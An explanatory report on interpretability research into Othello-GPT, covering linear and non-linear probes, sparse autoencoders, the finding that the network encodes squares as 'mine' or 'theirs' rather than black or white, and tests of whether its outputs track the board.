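# Why a Known Game State Does Not Tell Us a Game-Playing Network's Features

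## What is the difference between knowing a game's state and knowing a network's features?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal representations and computations. These descriptions are hard to check. If someone claims that a unit inside a language model represents irony, there is no known correct answer to compare the claim with. Some researchers therefore practise on much smaller networks that predict moves in a board game, usually Othello or chess. Anyone can replay such a game and record the exact position after every move, so researchers can compare their interpretations with a known position.

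Replaying a game under its rules fully determines the game state, meaning what stands on each square and whose turn it is. It doesn't determine the network's features, which are the variables that the network itself represents and uses, and which the researcher wants to list. Features depend on the particular network, and two networks could predict the same moves using different ones.

### Othello, and a network that predicts its moves

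Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) runs from it through one or more of the opponent's discs, with no gap, to another disc of the player's own colour. The opponent's discs in between are outflanked, and the player flips every outflanked disc to their own colour. A player must move if they can outflank a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

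The sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* opens with Black on C4 and White on C3. In the middle of the board this happens:

```
    start          Black C4         White C3
   C D E F         C D E F          C D E F
3  . . . .      3  . . . .       3  W . . .
4  . W B .      4  B B B .       4  B W B .
5  . B W .      5  . B W .       5  . B W .
6  . . . .      6  . . . .       6  . . . .
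```

Black plays C4, trapping the white disc on D4 between C4 and the black disc on E4, so D4 turns black. White then plays C3, trapping D4 on the diagonal between C3 and the white disc on E5, so D4 turns white again. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, though the moves are recorded only as C4 and C3.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind GPT), to continue lists of Othello moves. Its input is one token per move, from a vocabulary of 60 that covers every square except the four in the centre. The opening above is two tokens, C4 and C3. The network never receives a board, a colour or a rule, and nothing in the input marks C4 and C3 as neighbours. The vocabulary has no token for a forfeited turn, so the transcript does not explicitly record passes.

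The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and works with vectors of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, so the training rewarded legal moves regardless of whether they helped to win. They trained a second version on human championship games, but most later work uses the one trained on random games. On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

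Memorisation does not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, with every game that opens with C4 removed, which cut out a quarter of the game tree. On unfamiliar games, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, and found that the total stays low for most of a game but reaches 7.1% at move 58.

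### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A transformer has a vector called the residual stream at each position in the token sequence. It starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Part of that computation is attention, which brings in information from earlier moves, and the rest is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each of the 60 moves. In Othello-GPT, the residual stream has 512 numbers, and their values at a particular layer and move in a particular game are the network's activations there.

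The simplest way for a network to store a variable in such a vector is as a direction. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the variable is "on". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally store features this way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) called the hypothesis controversial and offered evidence for it from Othello-GPT in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

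A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable, which they choose beforehand, from a network's activations. For Othello, they replay many games, record the activations after each move, label each square from the replay, and train the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and picks the label with the highest score, so it can succeed only if the information lies along directions in activation space. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer that can combine several pieces of information before the probe picks a label.

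A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

where the *d*'s are fixed directions from a learned dictionary, *b* is a constant vector, and the *f*'s are non-negative amounts that change from one activation to the next. Training penalises two things, the error of the reconstruction and the total of the *f*'s, and the penalty on the total pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary can be much larger than the vector. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 directions on Othello-GPT's 512-number activations.

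Each unit of such a dictionary, a direction together with its amount, is a latent. The analyst looks at the games in which a latent is active and tries to work out what they have in common. Karvonen and colleagues, like many others, call these units features, but "latent" is safer because it doesn't imply that the unit matches anything the network uses.

### Why researchers turn to board games

A dictionary for a language model is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the features it should contain. Researchers instead use proxies, such as how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations and how few latents it needs to do so, or they inspect latents by hand. They can also generate artificial data from features they chose themselves. This gives them a complete list of features, but no network had to learn anything to produce the data.

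Karvonen and colleagues place board games between these two. The network learns its own internal variables from data generated by a process that people understand fully. Othello suits the purpose well because the tree of possible games is far too large to memorise, as Li and colleagues point out, while a short program can compute the board from the moves. Karvonen and colleagues also used a chess network with the same architecture, which was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. For both games they listed board-state properties, which are yes-or-no functions of the board such as "there is a knight on f3", and scored dictionaries by how well their latents matched these properties.

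Researchers know the features in artificial data because they put them there, but with a game they know only the state of the board. The term "ground truth" is used for both, although it is accurate for the features only with artificial data.

### Four claims about one square

Let P be the property "D4 is white", which is true after C4 and C3. There are four different things one might claim about P:

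1. The board has property P.
2. A probe can decode P from the network's activations.
3. The network represents P in a simple form, such as a direction.
4. The network uses P, so that its output depends on it.

Replaying the game shows that the board has property P, but it takes a successful probe to show that P can be decoded from the network's activations. Showing that P has its own direction requires a linear probe that does well, and clearly better than one given only information the network did not have to learn. Showing that the network uses P requires changing the activations in the middle of a run and checking whether the predicted moves change as they should.

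A toy network shows how a network's features can differ from the game's state. Suppose its residual stream holds two numbers relevant to D4. The number *s* is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The number *o* is +1 when the disc on D4 belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. After the moves C4 and C3, it is Black's turn and D4 is white, so *s* = +1 and *o* = −1. The disc's colour is always the product *s* × *o*, with +1 for black and −1 for white.

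A non-linear probe can learn this product and then read P from the activations without error, but no linear probe can. A linear probe computes *as* + *bo* + *k* for some constants *a*, *b* and *k*, and outputs "white" when the result is positive. D4 is white in two cases, (*s*, *o*) = (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so both *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k* must be positive. Adding them gives *k* > 0. D4 is black in the other two cases, so *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be negative, and adding those gives *k* < 0. No *k* satisfies both conditions, so the toy network has no direction for "D4 is white".

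The network also doesn't need to use disc colour. To find the legal moves, it has to find an empty square, then an unbroken run of the opponent's discs, then one of the mover's own discs, and ownership is enough for that. If we reverse *s* and keep the ownership of every square the same, every disc on the board changes colour but the list of legal moves stays the same. So P is true and perfectly decodable, even though the network has no direction for it and doesn't use it.

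Real networks show the same gaps, though less cleanly. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves, which a probe can use to predict the board. When Li and colleagues ran linear probes on a randomly initialised copy of Othello-GPT, the probes mislabelled between 27% and 29% of squares, whereas always guessing "empty" is wrong about half the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well the board can be predicted from a record of which player placed each disc, without working out any flips. This record gave an accuracy of 0.80, where chance is 0.46, while a linear probe for black, white and empty on the trained network reached only 0.74.

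A network also need not use the information that a probe can decode from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing downstream reads. Researchers can test for this with amnesic probing, which removes what a probe reads and then measures the network's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews that work, whose main finding was that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch and its reverse in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, a swap did change the answer, but probes recovered little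 about the count. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use what is stored at that point.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists met this problem earlier. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Hu and colleagues also caution that an intervention can show that a component matters to the output without showing what it computes.

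### From the board to the dictionary

With the four claims apart, it becomes possible to write out the reasoning that leads from a known board to an expectation about dictionaries:

1. The rules of Othello determine, after every move, which board-state properties hold.
2. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves almost without error, and probes can decode the board from its activations, so the network models the board internally.
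3. **The variables in which the network models the board are the properties on the analyst's list, one feature for each property. (This is the premise to test.)**
4. A good dictionary contains one latent for each feature of the network.
5. Therefore a good dictionary should contain one latent per board property.

Karvonen and colleagues do not put the argument in these words, and they warn that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". But one of those scores reaches its maximum only when every property on the list has a latent that detects it perfectly. A dictionary that falls short of this seems to be a worse account of the network only if something like premise 3 is true.

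Premise 1 is beyond dispute. Premise 2 has decent support, since Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both went beyond probing and changed the network's predictions by editing the board they had decoded. Premise 4 is weaker than it looks. Cao and colleagues describe a one-to-one match between latents and interpretable concepts as the goal of SAEs, which does not establish that SAEs achieve it. Hu and colleagues note that SAEs do not yield a unique decomposition, because individual latents can change between training runs even where the subspaces they span recur. This variation alone could cause a dictionary to fail to match the board.

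Premise 3 is a different sort of claim, because no information about the board can support it. The same position has many complete descriptions. One lists the colour of the disc on every square and who is to move. Another lists whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, and again who is to move. Each description can be computed from the other, so both are true of the board, and a sufficiently flexible probe will decode both. But they are different lists of variables, and a dictionary that matched one perfectly could score badly against the other. We have to study the network to find out which of them it uses, if it uses either. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "theirs", not black and white.

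## Does Othello-GPT encode black and white, or mine and theirs?

When Li and colleagues first studied Othello-GPT's internal activations, they concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. They had trained separate probes for each of its eight layers to classify every square as black, white or empty, which is how most people would describe an Othello board. Even the best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not far below the error of about 27% for a linear probe on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, with error falling from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh.

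A probe with a hidden layer could be flexible enough to compute the board from traces of the moves, even if the network doesn't represent the board. Li and colleagues tested this by training the same non-linear probes on the random network, where the error stayed above 25%. This suggests that the probes' accuracy on the trained network came mostly from what that network had learned. They concluded that the trained network represents the board, but that the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

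This result was awkward for interpretability researchers, because many of their methods look for directions. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, writes that a truly non-linear code would have made him notably more pessimistic about the field. He reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing colour from something simpler, which the network stored linearly, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, thought that the code really was non-linear.

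### A neuron that fired on every other move

Nanda found the answer in about 20 hours by studying one neuron. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, so that the square C1 went from legal to illegal. (He numbers columns from zero; this report numbers squares from one.) He then ran the network on both versions and copied individual activations from one run into the other to see which affected the network's score for C1. Copying a single neuron's value recovered 75% of the difference in score between the two runs.

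Next he looked at the positions where this neuron was most active. In some, D2 was white and E3 was black, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a single game the neuron tended to fire on every other move. This makes sense if the neuron responds when C1 is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the mover's own, so that the mover can play C1 and trap the disc on D2. The description isn't perfect, since this arrangement also appears in some positions where the neuron is inactive, but almost all of the neuron's strongest activations occur in positions that have it.

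Nanda guessed that linear probes had failed because the players alternate. To test this, he trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move, both still predicting black, white and empty. Both were nearly perfect. The direction for "black rather than white" in one probe was almost exactly the reverse of the same direction in the other. A probe trained on Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns once he swapped its black and white answers, though less well in the corners.

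In a cleaner experiment, Nanda and colleagues then labelled every square as mine, yours or empty from the view of the player to move, and trained one linear probe per layer on all moves together. They trained the probes on 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe labelled correctly at eight points in the network, in order of depth.

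| Depth | Linear, colour | Non-linear, colour | Linear, ownership | Linear, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | – | 90.9 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 34.5 |

A probe with 75% accuracy gets 16 squares wrong on an average board, while one with 99.6% accuracy gets about one square wrong in every four boards. Although the linear ownership probe is a simpler classifier than the non-linear colour probe, it is more accurate at every depth where the table has both.

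Two baselines help in judging these numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that always predicting a square's most common state at each move number, based on 60,000 training games, is right 61.8% of the time. Their other baseline, a probe on a random network, scored 35%, which is hard to interpret because always predicting "empty" is right about 47% of the time, and a properly trained probe shouldn't do worse than that. Li and colleagues got between 71% and 73% from linear colour probes on their random network, which is a safer figure to compare with. By that comparison, the linear colour probe does almost no better on Othello-GPT than on an untrained network.

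### Colour is a product

In the toy network of the previous section, *s* stood for the side to move (+1 for Black, −1 for White) and *o* for the disc's owner (+1 for the player to move, −1 for the opponent). The disc's colour *c*, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is their product:

*c* = *s* × *o*

and, since *s* × *s* = 1, multiplying both sides by *s* gives

*o* = *s* × *c*.

Any two of the three variables determine the third.

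This explains the results of Nanda's two probes. On Black's turns *s* is always +1, so colour and ownership have the same value, and the same direction encodes both. On White's turns *s* is always −1, so colour is ownership with the sign reversed, and the direction for "black" points the opposite way. Each probe was trained on only one player's turns, so colour was easy to recover linearly.

A single probe for all turns has to output the product, and as in the toy network, no linear function *as* + *bo* + *k* equals that product.

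One hidden layer removes the problem. The hidden units in Li and colleagues' probes apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough for one square:

*s* × *o* = ReLU(*s* + *o*) + ReLU(−*s* − *o*) − 1

If *s* and *o* are equal, one unit gives 2 and the other 0, so the result is +1. If they differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. Nanda conjectures, but did not test, that the non-linear colour probe learned something like this, extracting "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and combining them. The network adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and he suggests that a direction for the side to move might be found by subtracting the average vector for odd positions from the average for even ones.

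Ownership is the product of colour and the side to move, and colour is likewise the product of ownership and the side to move. If the network stored colour and the side to move as directions, and nothing else about who holds a square, linear probes would succeed on colour but fail on ownership, because they cannot compute the product. If it stored ownership and the side to move instead, they would succeed on ownership and fail on colour. Non-linear probes would succeed on both labels in either case, so the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues got with them could not show which one the network stores. The linear probing results do distinguish the two possibilities, and they indicate that the network stores ownership.

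Nanda and colleagues label discs "mine" or "theirs" by treating Black as the player to move at every odd step and White at every even step. This matches the rules until a player has to forfeit a turn, which the transcript doesn't record. From then on, "mine" refers to the wrong player's discs. Nanda left games with forfeited turns out of his first experiments.

### Why the colour probe stops at 75%

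A linear colour probe classifies three-quarters of squares correctly, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from identifying which squares are empty, so it is weak evidence that the network encodes colour.

Consider a game of 60 moves. The board holds 5 discs after the first move and 63 after the 59th, the last move that the network receives as input. The average is 34 discs on 64 squares, or 53%. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who report that always answering "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time. (One of their footnotes puts this error at 47%, which is really the share of squares that are empty.)

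Empty squares are easy to identify. A square outside the centre is filled exactly when its token has appeared in the transcript, and Li and colleagues point out that this makes "filled or empty" a linear function of the input. Suppose that a probe gets every empty square right and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc. Its accuracy is

47% + ½ × 53% ≈ 73%

which is about what Li and colleagues measured on the random network.

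It isn't obvious, though, that a linear probe should do no better than a coin toss on colour, because a linear rule can get three of the four combinations of *s* and *o* right, though not all four. For example, the rule "white if *s* − *o* − 1 is positive" is wrong only when White is to move and owns the disc. If the four combinations were equally common, this rule would be right about 75% of the time on discs and about 87% overall, which is far above the measured figure.

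Researchers train probes to minimise cross-entropy loss, not to maximise the number of right answers. This loss scores the probabilities that the probe gives and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose that some weights (*a*, *b*, *k*) achieve the lowest possible loss on the four equally common cases. By symmetry, the weights (*a*, −*b*, −*k*), (−*a*, *b*, −*k*) and (−*a*, −*b*, *k*) achieve the same loss. The loss is convex, so averaging these four sets of weights can't make it worse. Their average is zero for all three weights, so the trained probe gives black and white a probability of one half each.

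In real games the four combinations are not quite equally common, and this probably explains most of the remaining step from 73% to 75%. Each move adds discs to the side that made it and takes some from the other side, so the player whose turn it is usually has fewer. Let *d* be the opponent's lead in discs, as seen by the player to move. If that player flips *f* discs, the lead that the next player faces is 1 + 2*f* − *d*. In the opening C4, C3 from the previous section, White faces a lead of 3 after Black's move, and Black faces a lead of 0 after White's reply. If a typical move flips two discs, two successive leads add up to 5, which makes the average lead 2.5. With 34 discs on the board, the opponent then holds about 54% of them. A linear probe can exploit this using the side to move alone, by leaning towards white on Black's turns and towards black on White's. That brings the expected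 accuracy to

47% + 0.54 × 53% ≈ 75%.

The estimate assumes two flips per move, and some squares may also favour one colour for other reasons. Still, the estimate does not require a direction for the colour of any particular disc.

Li and colleagues' linear probes did slightly better than this, scoring 77% to 80% depending on the layer. The researchers split individual positions at random between training and validation, so positions from one game could end up in both, which may account for some of the difference. Even at 80%, the probe would get the colour right on only about 62% of discs.

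### What "non-linear" meant

Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, and later work has reproduced them, but their interpretation has changed. The network's activations do contain the colour of each disc, since a non-linear probe recovers it almost everywhere, but the network does not encode colour as a direction. The same activations can represent colour non-linearly and ownership linearly.

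Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation always equals the square of the distance between them. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or, equally well, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

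Researchers choose which labels to test, but which variable a linear probe can recover is a fact about the network, and it could have come out the other way. Li and colleagues tested for colour because the rules of Othello are written in terms of colour. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "*projecting our preconceptions*".

A successful linear probe still shows only that the ownership of each square corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along them, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

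### Heads that follow one player

The probes show which variable ends up in the residual stream, and the attention heads give some idea of how it gets there. At every point in the game, each head takes information from certain earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. These heads switch between attending to odd and even moves each time the turn passes.

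Nanda and colleagues describe attention heads that attend to odd positions in the transcript on one turn and even positions on the next, so the information they gather is already sorted into mine and theirs. This switching is evidence that the network encodes ownership. A network that tracked black and white could have a head for Black's moves, which would attend to the odd positions regardless of whose turn it was. Nanda mentions that he saw switching heads early in his investigation but missed their significance.

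In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) classified the heads of an eight-layer Othello network by this behaviour. About 62% of the heads in the first layer are "mine" or "theirs" heads, rising to 75% in the second and practically all in the third and fourth. The share is 87% in the fifth and sixth layers, then drops to 22% in the seventh and 27% in the eighth. The accuracy of their ownership probes rises from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.1% after the fifth and hardly changes after that. The network seems to sort moves by player while it is still computing the board state, and to do other things afterwards.

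An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, but not what the head does with it. The player who placed a disc often no longer owns it, because later moves flip discs. These heads can supply a starting point for working out ownership, but the network still has to account for the flips.

### Does the result hold for other networks?

Nanda and colleagues studied the same network Li and colleagues trained, so their result could have been specific to one training run. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own networks on over 20 million simulated games. In their network with eight layers and eight heads, linear probes for colour had accuracies between 74.9% and 75.8%, while linear probes for ownership reached up to 99.5%. At every layer, the ownership accuracies are within about 0.1 percentage points of those Nanda and colleagues report.

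They also trained smaller networks, down to a single layer with a single head, which still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Linear probes could decode ownership in all of them. Probe accuracy depended on the layer and hardly at all on the size of the network, so a probe on the first layer did about equally well in networks of one, four and eight layers. "Mine" and "theirs" heads appeared even in a one-layer network. In the one-layer networks, however, changing the decoded board did not change the predicted moves as it should have, so a network can contain the relative code without using it.

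Zhang (2026) reports a more distant replication in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The network plays on a 6×6 board and has six layers and only 128 numbers in its residual stream. Zhang trained it on games of random legal moves, then trained probes on activations from 5,000 games. Linear probes for ownership classified 79.0% of squares correctly after the first layer, 98.0% after the fifth and 96.8% after the last. Linear probes for colour never exceeded 75.5%. Non-linear probes added at most half a percentage point, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the code is approximately linear.

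The colour probe's accuracy is again consistent with it detecting the empty squares and little else. Zhang's games last 32 moves on average, so about 57% of the 36 squares are filled at a typical point in a game. Identifying every empty square correctly and guessing each disc at random would give an accuracy of about 72%. Allowing for the opponent's lead in discs, again assuming two flips per move, raises this to about 75%.

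Zhang's network also handles the order of moves differently. Li and colleagues' network has a learned vector for each position in the sequence, which could directly distinguish odd positions from even ones. Zhang's network uses rotary encoding, which gives attention heads the distance between two moves. A past move was "mine" or "theirs" depending on whether that distance is odd or even, but identifying it as Black's requires its position counted from the start of the game. This may make "mine" and "theirs" easier to learn than black and white, although the original network also learned "mine" and "theirs" with absolute positions available.

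### Splitting the code into squares and owners

The ownership probe learns 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares (mine, theirs and empty). It learns each square's directions separately, so they don't show that "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" have something in common, or that D4 and E4 are next to each other. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the 192 directions share parts in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

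They used an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in vectors. Each square gets a vector **r**, and each of the three states gets a vector **f**. To record that a certain square is in a certain state, one multiplies every entry of **r** by every entry of **f**, which gives a small table of numbers called the outer product. The whole board is the sum of the 64 tables:

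**B** = **r**(A1) **f**(state of A1)ᵀ + … + **r**(H8) **f**(state of H8)ᵀ

The probe learns the square vectors, the state vectors and a linear map that turns the network's activations into **B**. To find the state of D4, it computes **r**(D4)ᵀ **B** **f** for each of the three state vectors **f** and picks the state with the highest score. It uses the same three state vectors for every square, so it can't learn a separate meaning of "mine" for each one.

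With 52 numbers per square vector and 2 per state vector, this probe was right for 99% of squares, about the same as an ordinary linear probe. With only one number per state vector, it could not reach that accuracy. The learned state vectors are easy to interpret, since the main axis separates empty from filled and the second separates mine from theirs.

It is unclear how much of this is a discovery about the network. Lee and colleagues point out that the probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, but this comparison exaggerates the saving. Adding the same vector to all three of a square's directions leaves the linear probe's output unchanged, so two directions per square are enough. That makes 128 directions, or 65,536 parameters, and the real saving is about 14%. If each square vector had 64 numbers, there would be no saving, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge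 that the probe would then only rewrite the linear one.

They also compressed the linear probe with a standard method that ignores squares and states, keeping only the *k* most important components of its weight matrix. With *k* = 80, the compressed probe has about as many parameters as the tensor product probe but is right for only 85% of squares. It needs *k* = 120 to reach 99%. They infer that the split into squares and states captures structure beyond low rank. The comparison is a little unfair, because the tensor product probe, which is a linear probe of rank at most 52 × 2 = 104, was trained directly for accuracy, while the compression only approximates an already trained matrix. A linear probe trained from the start with rank 104 would be a fairer comparison.

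The geometry of the square vectors is stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues looked up the vectors nearest to each square's vector, and about 60% of them belonged to squares that touch that square on the board, even though nothing in the network's input marks squares as neighbours. Most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Li and colleagues had already seen a rough grid in the weights of their colour probes, but a fainter grid also appeared for the random network, so it was unclear how much of the structure the trained network had learned.

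Lee and colleagues dealt with this by training the same kind of probe on artificial activations. They gave every combination of square and state a random vector and added up the vectors for each position from real games. Any geometry in the resulting square vectors must come from the probe's design or from the statistics of Othello positions. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial activations, and 3% when they trained the probe on boards with randomly assigned states. So game statistics and the probe's design can produce part of the pattern, but more than half of it seems to come from the network.

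A list of 64 separate square labels doesn't show whether the network's codes for different squares are related. The tensor product probe shows that one small code for ownership can be used for every square, and that the codes for neighbouring squares resemble each other. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network computes tensor products or keeps squares and owners in separate subspaces. They also had to know in advance which structure to look for, just as earlier researchers had to choose between colour and ownership. Their result therefore leaves open what should count as one feature. The same activations can be described with a separate direction for "D4 is mine", or with one part for D4, one part for "mine" and a rule for combining them.

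## Which facts about the board does predicting legal moves require?

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on random legal moves, so its best prediction after any transcript spreads probability evenly over the legal-move set, the squares where the player to move may play. A network could predict this set perfectly while ignoring every fact about the position that never affects that set. Working out which facts do affect it shows which variables training rewards the network for computing, but not which ones the network represents, because it may store more than it needs.

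Cao and colleagues point out that some illegal moves would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. So the set of legal moves depends on whose turn it is as well as on the discs, but this doesn't yet mean that it depends on the colors black and white.

### Swapping the colours

Take a line of three squares, where the first is empty and the other two hold discs, and ignore the rest of the board. The player to move may play on the first square only if the second holds an opponent's disc and the third holds one of their own. There are eight cases, which form four pairs:

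| Black to move | White to move | From the mover's view | First square legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| . W B | . B W | empty, theirs, mine | yes |
| . B W | . W B | empty, mine, theirs | no |
| . B B | . W W | empty, mine, mine | no |
| . W W | . B B | empty, theirs, theirs | no |

Whether a move is legal can be determined from which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent. In each row, the second position swaps both the disc colours and the player to move, and the answer stays the same. Knowing only the colours isn't enough, because Black can play in the empty square of ". W B" but White can't.

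The same holds for the whole board. Let *x* be any position, and let *x*′ be the same position with every disc's colour and the side to move reversed. The rules depend only on which squares are empty, which hold the mover's discs and which hold the opponent's. These are the same in *x* and *x*′, so the two positions have the same legal moves. Any such move flips the same discs in both and gives the turn to the other player, so the new positions are again colour swaps of each other. If the player to move has to forfeit the turn in one position, they have to forfeit it in the other. By induction, every sequence of moves that is legal from *x* is also legal from *x*′.

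The relative board, which records whether each disc belongs to the mover or the opponent, is therefore enough to predict the current legal moves and all later ones. The absolute board, which records each disc's colour and the side to move, adds only one bit. That bit tells us whether the mover is Black or White, and the legal moves never depend on it.

It is also easy to work out whose turn it is. Every move adds one disc, so in a game without forfeited turns Black moves when the number of discs is even and White moves when it is odd. Two transcripts without forfeits that lead to the same relative board must therefore lead to the same absolute board. An experiment that only checks which transcripts a network treats alike can rarely distinguish the two descriptions, but linear probes can, as the results for colour and ownership showed.

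### When even ownership is more than the task needs

Suppose that only the corner A1 is empty. Its row, column and diagonal each contain seven discs. A move on A1 is legal if, along at least one of these three lines, the nearest disc belongs to the opponent and at least one disc further out belongs to the mover.

So only 21 discs affect whether A1 is legal, and the other 42 could belong to either player. Those 42 can't affect later moves either, because the game ends once A1 is filled or neither player can move there. They still help decide who wins, but Othello-GPT isn't trained to predict the winner. There are 2⁶³ relative boards with only A1 empty, about nine billion billion, including those that play could never reach. On each of them, the set of legal moves is either A1 alone or empty.

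This is an extreme case from the very end of a game. In the middle of a game, nearly every disc lies on a line with some empty square, and a disc that has no effect now may have one soon. Here are two lines, with Black to move:

```
          1 2 3 4 5 6
Line X    . W B B B .
Line Y    . W B W B .
```

If we consider only these squares, Black's only legal move in each line is on square 1. After that move, White can play on square 6 in line Y, trapping the disc on square 5, but not in line X. The disc on square 4 determines whether White can make this move, although it didn't affect Black's legal moves.

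This gives three ways of grouping positions, from finest to coarsest:

| Grouping | Positions count as the same if they share | Enough to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute board | every disc's colour and the side to move | all legal moves, now and later |
| Relative board | every disc's owner | all legal moves, now and later |
| Legal-move set | the squares where the mover may play | legal moves now |

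The corner example shows that a coarser grouping of positions than the relative board is enough to predict all later legal moves. The relative board separates some positions that have the same legal continuations.

### Do networks treat the same board alike?

Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so we can test these groupings from a network's outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking whether a network's next move is legal is too weak a test. They describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and any column with space is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a network that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 picks a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it stores nothing about the board.

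Their tests use whole continuations instead. For the compression test, they simulated 1,000 random Othello games and picked boards that at least two games had reached by different openings. They then sampled 30 continuations from the network after one opening, keeping to moves with a probability above 1%, and checked whether every move also had a probability above 1% after the other opening. A single failure gave that pair of openings a score of zero. The distinction test used pairs of different boards. Its recall is the share of continuations legal from only one board that the network also accepts from only that board, and its precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

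They ran the tests on both of Li and colleagues' networks.

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network is probably not as bad as its score of zero suggests. A network trained on random games gives all legal moves similar probabilities, which are well above the 1% threshold unless there are very many legal moves. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games may give many legal moves probabilities close to the threshold, where a small difference in probability between two openings is enough to fail the test.

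Another experiment avoids this problem because it checks only legality. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. With 1% of moves replaced, the championship network completed 66% of games without an illegal move, and with 10% replaced it completed only 5%. The network trained on random games stayed at 97% or above even when half the moves were replaced. At a rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replacement, so the championship network made an illegal move in roughly three-quarters of those games. It seems to rely on patterns that hold in expert play rather than on a general way of working out the board.

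The other network's good scores show that its outputs are consistent with the board, at least for the positions tested. These came mostly from early in the game, because among a thousand random games, two rarely reach the same board later on. But the scores don't show which variables the network uses. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that predicts exactly the legal moves after every transcript has recovered the whole game by their definition. Such a network would pass whether it used colours, ownership or something else.

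### Boards or shared legal moves?

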